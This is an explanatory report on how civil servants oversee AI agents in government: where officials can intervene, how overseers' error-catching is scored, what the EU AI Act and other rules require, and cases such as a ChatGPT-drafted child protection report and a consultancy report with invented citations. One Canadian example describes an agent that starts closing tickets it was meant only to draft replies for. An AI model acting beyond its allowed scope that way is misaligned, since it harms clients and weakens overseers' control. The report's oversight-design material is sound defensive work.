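# What civil servants need to understand to oversee AI agents acting on their behalf

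## AI agents in government and the work of overseeing them

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by planning and taking steps itself, using tools such as email, databases or case-management software. Governments have begun to test agents on administrative work such as filling in forms, writing letters and preparing decisions. A delegated action is a step that an agent takes on behalf of an official or public body that remains answerable for it. The overseer is the official who sets the agent's task, checks its work and can correct or stop it.

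Overseeing an agent probably takes several skills, which governments hope to teach through training. A course could make officials better at catching an agent's mistakes. It could also lead them to trust the agent more without making them any better at catching its mistakes, in which case more mistakes would get through than before. To tell which has happened, an evaluator needs to know what an agent does, when an official can intervene, and how to score the interventions.

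### How an agent differs from a chatbot and from older automation

Suppose a claimant messages her benefits office to say that her seventeen-year-old daughter moved out on "3/5". An agent identifies the change in the message. It looks up the claimant's record, which lists the household members and the current award, and recalculates the award without the daughter. It writes to the claimant, telling her the new amount and asking her to repay whatever the office has overpaid since the move. Then it updates the file.

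An AI agent runs a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in a loop. Software gives the model the goal, a list of the tools it may use and the results so far. The model produces the next step, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the job is finished or the agent gets stuck.

An official with a chatbot could deal with the same message, but she would paste it in, ask for a draft letter, then send the letter and change the record herself. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes generative AI, which may describe what should happen, from agentic AI, which can attempt to do it.

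Older automated decision systems also act, and have done so in benefits offices for decades, but they follow steps that programmers set in advance, such as applying a particular formula when a certain field changes. An agent works out its own steps as it goes. If a message is unclear, it might search another register, email the claimant for proof, or make an assumption and carry on, even if nobody has written a rule for any of these. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which published an addendum on agents to its technical standard for government AI in June, draws the same contrast. It says that earlier technology digitised processes, whereas agents pursue outcomes and adapt through feedback.

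As a result, an agent's mistakes spread further. Suppose the claimant wrote "3/5" to mean 3 May and the agent read it as 5 March. Even if the agent does every later step correctly, the sum will be based on the wrong date and the letter will demand that she repay two months' money she was entitled to. The file will also record 5 March, which the next official or agent will take as established. A chatbot could misread the date just as easily, but its mistake would stay in a draft until somebody used it.

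Terms vary slightly. Since its February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, the OECD has reserved "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods with little supervision. A caseworker is responsible for a letter written by AI, regardless of how many agents worked on it.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

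In the survey behind the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of 36 member countries reported using AI in at least one area of government, and 64% reported using generative AI, mostly for lower-risk work such as drafting, search and summaries. The answers mostly cover 2023 and 2024, which was early in the use of AI agents.

Agents themselves are mostly at the stage of trials and guidance. In August 2025 the UK government invited AI companies to help it test agents that would act for citizens. Its *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* named employment support as a likely first use. Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI admin helpers to boost convenience for citizens* reported a plan to have agents in national services as soon as 2027. A casework assistant for benefits decisions, which is closer to the example above, won the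 UK Civil Service's AI and data competition in May 2026 (Horton, 2026, *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge*). It was a proposal, chosen from 252 entries, and was still some way from being used by caseworkers. The prize was £50,000 of technical support to develop it.

Officials in charge of digital government know that their work with AI agents is at an early stage. In September 2026, a new OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government introduced itself in the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*. The group aims to find out what governing with agents should look like in practice. It sits under the OECD's working party of senior digital officials, and its members come from governments in different parts of the world. They do not expect agents to develop identically in each of their countries, but they agree that agents could be of real value to the public and that capabilities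 are developing faster than safeguards. Cyber-security agencies from five countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, had already issued the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*. The Digital Transformation Agency expects government to move from experimentation to active use as the technology matures.

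### Where an official can step in

How much of an agent's work an official sees depends on how her office has set up the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver is involved only when the agent fails or needs permission for something risky, and an observer watches. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these five levels and pairs greater autonomy with stricter controls.

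In the benefits office, the official's first chance to oversee the agent comes before the claimant has written anything. Whoever sets the task decides the agent's purpose, which records it can open and what it may do to them. The Government of Canada tells departments to make agents read-only by default and to add the ability to send or update only for the step that needs it. It also wants users to see a short, plain-language list of what the agent can and cannot do. An office that followed this advice might let the agent recalculate awards and draft letters, but require a person's agreement before it asks anyone for money.

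Approval comes next. Of the agent's steps, only sending the letter and updating the file change anything outside the agent. For steps that send, publish, approve, spend or update records, the Government of Canada requires human confirmation unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and the step is trivially reversible. A letter demanding repayment meets neither condition. The official can approve a single step (send this letter) or a whole plan (take 5 March as the date, recalculate, ask for the money back). The wrong date is easier to catch in the plan, because the letter looks fine on its own.

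One weakness of approvals is that people click through them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" among its open questions. IMDA, Singapore's regulator of digital industries, tells organisations to keep human approval for significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit the human oversight regularly as well as the agent.

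An official can also watch the agent as it works, which is practical for one difficult claim but not for a thousand. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* allows either a human "in the loop", who approves steps, or a human "on the loop", who monitors the agent and intervenes when something looks wrong. In both cases it calls for agencies to make a named human accountable for what the agent does, even when the agent has taken many steps on its own.

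Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards depends on the action log, the record the software keeps of what the agent did. The agent must not write this log itself, and the Government of Canada asks for logs to be kept in a system the agent cannot change. Later review can also show patterns that no single approval would. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or halts an individual output, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks across many cases and changes the system. For example, a wrong date in one letter looks like a slip, but a reviewer who sees that the agent has swapped day and month in forty letters can recognise a fixable fault.

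Last, the official can stop the agent. The Government of Canada illustrates this with an example of an agent that sorts service requests and drafts replies. Its designers meant it only to draft, but during a surge in demand it also starts closing tickets, because certain reply actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a ticket as resolved. Some clients get incomplete service as a result. In the well-run version, the agent pauses itself and alerts staff when it attempts a closure, and the staff have a one-click stop button and have already rehearsed how to reopen the affected tickets. The rehearsal matters about as much as the button, because stopping an agent does not help the people it has already dealt with.

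### What an overseer needs in order to make a difference

An official may formally have all these openings and still change nothing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, examines when a human overseer reduces risk. It argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions, each to a degree that suits the context.

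A civil servant overseeing an AI agent needs causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. In a benefits office, for example, clicking the reject button must hold the letter back. If letters go out at midnight whatever she clicks, the button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. An observer who watches the agent closely but cannot stop it also lacks causal power.

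She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation, even if imperfect, to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. For the letter about the daughter, she needs to see the claimant's own message as well as the agent's summary, know that agents can misread dates, and understand what will happen if she rejects the letter.

Self-control here means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. If the job is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help drifting off, the oversight fails through little fault of hers. The remaining condition is fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. A caseworker whose manager counts cleared claims has a reason to put clearing them ahead of reducing risk.

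Sterz and colleagues think training could in principle help with all four conditions, for instance by teaching people to notice when their attention is slipping, or to perform manoeuvres that give them more control. That seems right, but a course can't add a reject button to the software or lengthen the forty seconds that a rota allows for each letter. They also list time pressure, conflicting roles and poor job design among the things that undermine oversight, and managers and software designers control those. Even accountability can backfire, they argue, since an official who must file a report each time she overrides the system may stop overriding it. Training helps most with knowledge, somewhat with attention and motivation, and hardly at all with power.

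Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. An official without them is not morally responsible for the wrong letter, whoever is legally accountable for it. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, while the organisation has an illusion of control.

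### Scoring an overseer

The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, considers oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This standard rules out counting signatures as a measure of effectiveness, but leaves open how to measure the impact. The usual vocabulary distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting AI output or action that is wrong, from under-reliance, which is rejecting output or action that is right. Both terms describe what people do, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) insist in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is a behaviour and not a feeling about the software.

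A frequent cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it. Sterz and colleagues point out that this is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational to focus on other things.

Discernment is the ability to tell right output from wrong, as distinct from general trust or general suspicion. An example shows why it needs a name of its own. Take 1,000 actions by the benefits agent, of which 50 are wrong. Overseer A rejects 20% of everything that reaches her, without regard to whether it is right. She stops 10 wrong actions and blocks 190 right ones. Overseer B stops 40 wrong actions and blocks 19 right ones. A simple measure of oversight quality is the share of wrong actions stopped minus the share of right actions blocked:

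$$\text{A: } \frac{10}{50}-\frac{190}{950}=0.20-0.20=0 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{40}{50}-\frac{19}{950}=0.80-0.02=0.78$$

A perfect overseer would score 1. The table adds a colleague who approves everything.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions stopped (of 50) | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Right actions blocked (of 950) | 190 | 19 | 0 |
| Oversight quality | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
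| Actions handled correctly | 77.0% | 97.1% | 95.0% |

A looks busy because she rejected 200 actions, but only 5% of them were wrong. That is the same rate as among all the actions, so she did no better than if she had chosen at random. Of the 59 actions B rejected, 40 were wrong. The bottom row is misleading because the agent is usually right. Someone who never checks anything handles 95% of actions correctly, far more than A and not much less than B.

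A training course could change how often A rejects actions without teaching her to tell right ones from wrong ones. After a course consisting of warnings, she might reject 40% of all actions. She would then stop 20 errors, twice as many as before, which would count as a success in a trial that measured only errors caught. But she would also block 380 right actions, and her score would still be 0. After a course that made her more comfortable with AI, she might reject only 10%. She would then stop 5 errors, half as many as before, but the share of actions she handled correctly would rise from 77% to 86%, which would count as a success in a trial that measured only accuracy.

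Psychologists' standard method for separating these effects is signal detection theory, which measures a person's sensitivity (how well she distinguishes signal from noise) separately from her criterion (how much evidence she wants before she objects). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to human oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement with the AI can both conceal a shift in the criterion. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use the theory to score checking tasks in a test of how well people work with AI. Studies that use the theory often report sensitivity as $d'$, which is $z(\text{share of wrong stopped}) - z(\text{share of right blocked})$, where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. B's $d'$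 is about 2.9 and A's is 0.

The simple difference weighs errors by their share and ignores the harm they do. With these numbers, missing one wrong action lowers the score by 0.02, and so does blocking 19 right ones. That may be about fair if the wrong action is a false demand for two months' money and the blocked ones are letters that go out a day late. But if each blocked action leaves a family without its payment, the equal weighting is unfair, and the office should count the two kinds of mistake separately and decide how much weight to give each.

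Evaluations of AI tools and training usually focus on time saved, but a reviewer who approves everything saves the most time. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons, apart from trust, that people rely on AI, so a gain in speed may mean that people have stopped checking. Only 10 of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey measured any impact of their AI uses, while half based decisions to adopt AI partly on evidence of potential efficiency or cost savings.

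Confidence is also a poor guide to how well people check AI output. Asking people to rate this skill measures what they believe about it, which Peh and colleagues distinguish from the skill itself. Most available questionnaires rely on such self-ratings. Peh and colleagues cite a review that found 16 AI literacy scales, of which only 3 tested performance.

How much a person trusts an AI system is a poor guide to whether she relies on it appropriately. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe that a person may greatly trust a system that happens to agree with her without ever assessing its advice, while another may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. They reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI at the right moments. In 20 of them the participants were novices, so even the better-designed evidence mostly concerns people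 unlike an experienced caseworker.

To calculate a score like A's or B's, an office has to know which actions were wrong, and the approvals don't show that. Someone has to redo a sample of cases by hand, as the Government of Canada recommends doing from time to time, or plant errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

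## What laws and competency frameworks require of the people who oversee AI

Laws on AI oversight mostly require an office to pick suitable reviewers, train them and give them a way to reject or stop what the AI does. They seldom require the office to find out how many mistakes those reviewers catch. The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The EU amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

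### The EU AI Act

The Act's main duties on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The benefits agent that recalculates an award and demands repayment would almost certainly qualify. An agent that only sorted incoming post might not, because the Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. A supplier that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market.

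The Act divides duties between the "provider", which develops the system, and the "deployer", which uses it. In the example, the deployer is the benefits office. The caseworker who reviews the letters is neither, so the Act sets expectations for her indirectly, through what the provider must make possible and what the benefits office must arrange.

In the European Commission's text, *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseer must be able to do five things, each "as appropriate and proportionate". The first is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something has gone wrong. The second is to remain aware of automation bias. The third is to interpret the output correctly, which for the repayment letter means seeing that the sum depends on reading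 "3/5" as 5 March. The fourth is to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all. The fifth is to interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Staying aware of automation bias is the weakest of these. A caseworker could pass a quiz on the subject and still approve the letter with the wrong date. The five abilities do not include catching a wrong output. It seems fair to read the word "effectively" in the article as requiring overseers to catch at least some errors, but the article gives no measure of effectiveness, so an office would have to supply its own.

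Article 14 goes further for AI that identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces. An authority may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. This is the only case in which the article requires somebody to check a result. EU or national lawmakers can waive the need for a second person in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

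The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the office's own duties. The office must assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define any of these four things. Training is the easiest to document, so it is tempting to treat a certificate as proof of competence. Authority and support depend on management, much like the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer.

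Article 26 also requires the office to monitor the system, so somebody has to look across cases as well as at single letters. If the office has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator without undue delay. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. If it kept them for only six months, it might have no logs to consult when a claimant disputed a repayment in the seventh month.

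### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025 to every provider and deployer, whether or not the system is high-risk. It originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff (quoted in Data Protection Report, 2025). Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and the article explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

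The European Union explains the change in the regulation's preamble. Stakeholders had reported that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated that it added to compliance costs, particularly for smaller companies. The amended article applies in the same way to a ministry with thousands of caseworkers.

Before the amendment, the European Commission's guidance warned that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". Reading instructions may still teach them too little, although it may now be harder to fault an office that relies on it. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations that set common objectives. The examples and recommendations could restore some of the precision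 the article has lost.

The Omnibus kept the requirement of "necessary competence" for people who oversee high-risk systems. Its wording is unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. But the Omnibus postponed the requirement, along with Article 14. Both were due to apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The EU's reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. A benefits office in the EU therefore already has a duty to support its staff's AI literacy, but its duty to appoint competent overseers will not apply until December 2027.

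Some systems will have longer to comply. If a supplier lawfully placed a type and model of system on the market before the relevant date, the requirements do not apply to it until someone significantly changes its design. For systems meant for public authorities, however, the Act as adopted in 2024 set a final deadline of 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside an agent counts as a significant change. Suppliers do this often, so the answer could determine when many existing agents must comply.

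The Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the view that the existing definitions are broad enough to cover them, so a high-risk agent will have to meet the same requirements as any other high-risk system. It calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Act's oversight rules are better suited to systems that only give advice. Three of the five abilities in Article 14 concern the system's *output*, and the warning about automation bias applies in particular to systems that provide information or recommendations for a person's decision. An overseer can simply disregard a recommendation, but once an agent has sent a letter, "reversing the output" means writing to the claimant again, correcting the file and returning any money she has paid. Stopping an agent is also harder than stopping a scoring tool,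 because the agent may be partway through a task. If it stops after sending the letter but before updating the file, the claimant has a demand that does not appear in her record.

### Rules in the United States, Canada, Britain and Singapore

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21, sets rules for how American federal agencies use AI. Its stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to the National Law Review's summary, agencies using such systems must train people and put safeguards in place for human intervention, offer remedies or appeals to those affected, and pause any use that falls short of the minimum requirements. The training must be periodic and product-specific,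 and the memorandum mentions assessing operators alongside it. This comes closer than the EU's Article 4 to requiring proof that operators have learned something, though each agency decides what the assessment involves.

The Federation of American Scientists compared the memorandum with the one it replaced and found that agencies now do more of the work of building their own safeguards. It expects smaller and poorer agencies to struggle, including some whose tools most affect people on low incomes. Whether the stricter rules apply depends on how officials classify a system. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the government's personnel office advised in August that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs more scrutiny. The word "supports" may understate such a system's influence if a hiring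 manager follows it nearly every time.

Finding people to oversee AI agents is also a problem. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contracts. Rojas would have agents do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke at the same event in favour of keeping humans in the loop. Network monitoring can reveal a good deal in IT and security, where Rojas works, but it would reveal very little about a benefits letter with the wrong date in it, because the agent would have used only the records and tools it was allowed to use.

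Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist or replace an official's judgement in administrative decisions. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score determines which of four impact levels applies. The system may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two. Training requirements also rise with the level. At the top level, employees must take recurring courses and the department must be able to verify that they have completed them, which is much easier than verifying skill. The Directive predates agents built on language models, but the word "replace" is broad enough to include them. The Government of Canada covers agents specifically in a separate guide.

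The British government's AI Playbook (2025) is guidance for civil servants with ten principles. The first is to know what AI is and what its limitations are. The fourth is to have meaningful human control at the right stages, which includes having people validate high-risk decisions influenced by AI. Where nobody can review each output in time, as with a public chatbot, the Playbook tells departments to build in human control at other stages, such as testing before release. The ninth principle is to have the skills to implement and use AI. The principles apply to all kinds of AI and set no separate duties for agents.

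Singapore's framework is the only one of these written for agents from the start. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced it at Davos in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It is guidance for organisations in general, with no special rules for the civil service. IMDA, which developed it, considers automation bias a bigger concern as agents become more capable, and concludes that organisations must adapt how they keep a human in the loop. IMDA also warns that responsibility is harder to assign with agents, because older methods assumed a fixed workflow, whereas several parties, including outside vendors, may contribute to what an agent does. It therefore tells organisations to define who is responsible for what, both internally and with suppliers. IMDA revised the framework on 20 May 2026, and according to Baker McKenzie (2026) the new version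 has case studies of how organisations have dealt with automation bias and with agents supplied by third parties.

Singapore's framework and Canada's newer guide assume that a caseworker will receive a proposed step, such as a payment or a change to a record, which she can allow or refuse. The EU and American rules mostly assume that she will consider the system's output before acting herself. An office could comply with the EU and American rules by training people to read recommendations critically, and still have nobody who knows how to undo what an agent has done.

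### What the competency frameworks count as skill

Laws that require competence leave others to define it, and an office might look to competency frameworks for a definition. Annapureddy, Fornaroli and Gatica-Perez wrote *Generative AI Literacy: Twelve Defining Competencies* partly with government officials in mind. Their framework starts with basic AI literacy, knowledge of generative models, and knowledge of what the tools can and cannot do. It then covers the skills of using the tools, detecting AI-generated content, assessing output, writing prompts, and programming and fine-tuning. It also includes knowledge of the contexts in which people use generative AI, its ethical implications and the law, as well as the ability to keep learning.

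Only one of the twelve, assessing output, is directly about catching errors. Three are about using, prompting and programming the tools. Detecting AI-generated content establishes who or what wrote a text, but a caseworker already knows that the agent wrote the letter. A broader count of checking skills would include knowledge of limitations, ethics and law, since a reviewer who knows the law on overpayments is more likely to notice an unlawful demand. That makes four for checking and three for use, with the rest as general background. But all four concern things a person knows or reads. None covers how to find or handle a wrong action by comparing what the agent did with its instructions, reading its action log, or stopping it and repairing the damage.

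UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation: Competencies for Civil Servants* (2022) has a different purpose. Judging by its headings, it is a framework for people who plan and run digital projects. It lists three domains (digital planning and design, data use and governance, and digital management and execution) and five attitudes (trust, creativity, adaptability, curiosity and experimentation). Data governance includes matters that bear on oversight, such as privacy, but none of the eight headings is about finding mistakes in a system's work. At least four of them (the planning and management domains, creativity and experimentation) are about getting new things built. That focus suits a framework for digital transformation, and UNESCO published it before agents were in common use. It would be a problem, though, if an office adopted the framework as its definition of the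 competence that Article 26 requires.

If an office built a twelve-part course on the first framework, with equal time for each part, it would spend a twelfth of the course on "assessing output", the skill its overseers most need. Counting headings is a crude test, though, because a good teacher could fit a lot of checking practice under that one.

### Green's objection to requiring human oversight

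Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), doubts that this competence can be assumed. He surveyed 41 policies from various governments. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them permit the use of algorithms on the assumption that a person will correct the errors. Green argues that the available evidence suggests people cannot do this, because they do not reliably tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and they override the algorithm in the wrong cases.

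If that is so, the requirement is harmful as well as ineffective. A government that wants to use a flawed or contentious algorithm can point to the human overseer as the safeguard, which gives both the public and the government a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, blame tends to fall on the official who approved the output rather than on the agency that chose the tool or the vendor that sold it. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly criticized people who treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

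Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and give empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A claimant told to pay money needs someone who can hear her objection, give her reasons and change the decision. That person can help even if they are poor at spotting mistakes unaided, because the claimant supplies the missing information, such as that she meant the third of May. The American memorandum requires remedies or appeals for this reason, and Canada's Directive requires departments to tell people how they can challenge a decision. Naming an official who must answer for the outcome may also make managers more careful about what they let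 an agent do.

This is a good argument for having people hear appeals. It is a weaker argument for having a caseworker approve letters before they go out, which is the kind of oversight Green mainly criticizes. Appeals help only the people who make them, and some claimants will pay a false demand because it came from the government. If the official named as accountable had no means to prevent the mistake, they are there only to take the blame, as Green fears.

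How far Green's first premise holds, and whether training can change that, are empirical questions. Most overseers might do badly under present conditions, and some of them might do well after the right practice. The second half of the objection does not depend on the answers, because a law that accepts a human overseer as a safeguard without requiring evidence that the overseer catches mistakes will accept good and bad oversight alike.

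### Turning the duties into tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* describes a trade-off for anyone who has to enforce such duties. A checklist (is there a stop button, has the overseer taken the course?) is cheap, but oversight that does not work can still pass. Testing real overseers on realistic cases is more informative, but it costs more and must be repeated for each setting. An office could reasonably use checklists for things that are either present or absent, such as the stop button, and spend its testing budget on checking what overseers do.

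The tests below are suggestions for the benefits office, and the laws don't require them. Several involve planting errors in letters, and the office would have to keep those letters from being sent to real claimants.

| Legal duty | What the person must be able to do | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand capacities and limitations (EU, Article 14) | Predict where the agent is likely to go wrong | Show her twenty claims and ask which need a closer look, then compare her choices with the agent's known errors |
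| Remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Keep checking after a long run of correct work | Plant errors late in a normal day's queue, and count the right actions she blocks as well as the wrong ones she stops |
| Interpret output correctly (Article 14) | Find the assumption on which a result depends | Give her the letter, the claimant's message and the action log, and ask which date the agent used and why |
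| Override or reverse (Article 14) | Reject a wrong step and undo one already taken | Have her reject a test letter and confirm that the system holds it, then have her correct a test record |
| Interrupt the system (Article 14) | Stop the agent and find out whom it has affected | Run an unannounced drill, timing the halt and checking her list of unfinished cases |
| Competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) | Use her judgement without penalty and with enough time | Measure the minutes she has per case, and see what happens to her rejections and to her performance rating |
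| Monitor and suspend (Article 26) | Recognise a fault that recurs across cases | Plant the same date error in several files and see whether she reports a pattern or corrects them one at a time |
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Check better after a course than before it | Give her matched sets of planted errors before and after, since the law sets no level to reach |
| Remedies or appeals (US memorandum, Canadian Directive) | Reconsider a decision in the light of what the claimant says | Stage an appeal with new information and see whether she changes the decision and can explain it |

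## How officials have handled automated advice: investigations, case records and experiments

Green argues against human oversight on the grounds that people do not reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. Three kinds of evidence bear on whether this is true of public officials. Regulators and journalists have investigated cases in which a department passed on faulty text that AI had written or probably written. Researchers have examined the records of a child-welfare hotline whose software was showing staff some wrong scores. Other researchers have run experiments in which officials received made-up recommendations and chose whether to follow them.

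All of this evidence concerns advice. A program produced a text, a score or a recommendation, and a person then decided what to do with it. An agent can act without waiting for that decision, so if the caseworker in the benefits office does nothing, the repayment letter may still go out. The evidence is therefore better for judging whether officials notice mistakes than for judging whether they would stop an agent in time.

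### A child protection report in Victoria

Around September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court, which uses such reports to decide whether a child needs protection and what kind of order to make. The child was young, and the parents faced charges relating to sexual offences, though not against the child. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, investigated. Its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) gives an unusually full account of who read the report and what they missed.

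The worst passage concerned a doll that, according to the court report, the father had used for sexual purposes. The report later listed the same doll among the family's strengths, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" with which the parents supported the child's development. Elsewhere it described sexual and violent behaviour as "alleged misconduct". A judge who relied on these passages would have thought the home safer than it was.

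The worker, who claimed to check and edit whatever ChatGPT produced, left the passage about the doll in the report. The team manager reviewed and approved it. About a week after the report went to the court, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's legal representatives read it and noticed the odd language and inadequate risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the mistake had not changed any decision about the child.

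To catch this, someone had to compare each strength that the report claimed for the parents with the facts that had brought the family to court. The manager had both in the same document. A manager needs no knowledge of AI to see that this doll was not evidence of good parenting, and one who read the two passages side by side would very probably have objected. The manager probably skimmed a fluent report by a colleague, but this is a guess, because we can't tell from a signature how closely anyone read.

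OVIC also found a breach of privacy. It concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had typed names and other personal details of the mother, father, carer and child into ChatGPT, and so had disclosed them to OpenAI. The worker denied this and said they had removed anything identifying. OVIC doubted this for three main reasons. The passages that looked like ChatGPT's work were full of names. The worker used the tool to save time, and removing every name and then putting it back would have taken up much of the time saved. Colleagues also indicated that the worker had entered clients' names when showing them how the tool worked. The department's records could not settle the matter because they showed who had visited the ChatGPT website but not what they had typed. Reviewing the finished report could not have prevented the disclosure, so the safeguard has to come before anyone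 types anything, for instance a block on the website or a rule that staff know and follow.

The report's style helped reveal that the worker had used ChatGPT. The department later listed other signs, including American spelling and overly sophisticated sentences. Senior staff looked for signs like these in 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found indications of ChatGPT in 100. But they often could not tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice in the unit, and they sometimes disagreed with each other. Anyone can also ask a chatbot for Australian spelling and plain sentences, so it would be a mistake to build a training course around such signs.

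The department told OVIC that it had already trained its staff. It had online modules on privacy, security and human rights, and in May 2023 it held three sessions, for managers and leaders only, that covered the risks of generative AI. About 550 staff attended a lunchtime talk on AI in October 2023, and 500 attended another in March 2024. The October talk was mostly about phishing, with one bullet point on "risks and limitations", and the March talk was largely about hackers. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The chief information officer emailed them to ask what they used it for, and ten replied.

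OVIC decided that the risks in child protection were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone". It ordered the department to forbid child protection staff from using such tools and to block the tools until November 2026. The order was a reasonable response to this department, but it is not evidence that training fails, because nobody had taught these staff how to check an AI draft.

### Invented references in a report to the Australian government

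In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers (City AM, *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*). The department put Deloitte's 237-page report, dated 4 July 2025, on its website. The published version cited research papers that did not exist and, according to Fortune (2025), contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

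Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media. The Australian Financial Review ran its first story on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released emails that include a journalist's enquiry about the errors. One of the references in question was a book on welfare law attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, with a publisher, a year and page numbers. On 27 August the department passed on a second enquiry, about court cases. The Department of Finance also wrote to Deloitte about the footnotes. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) dates the corrected version to 26 September and describes the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee.

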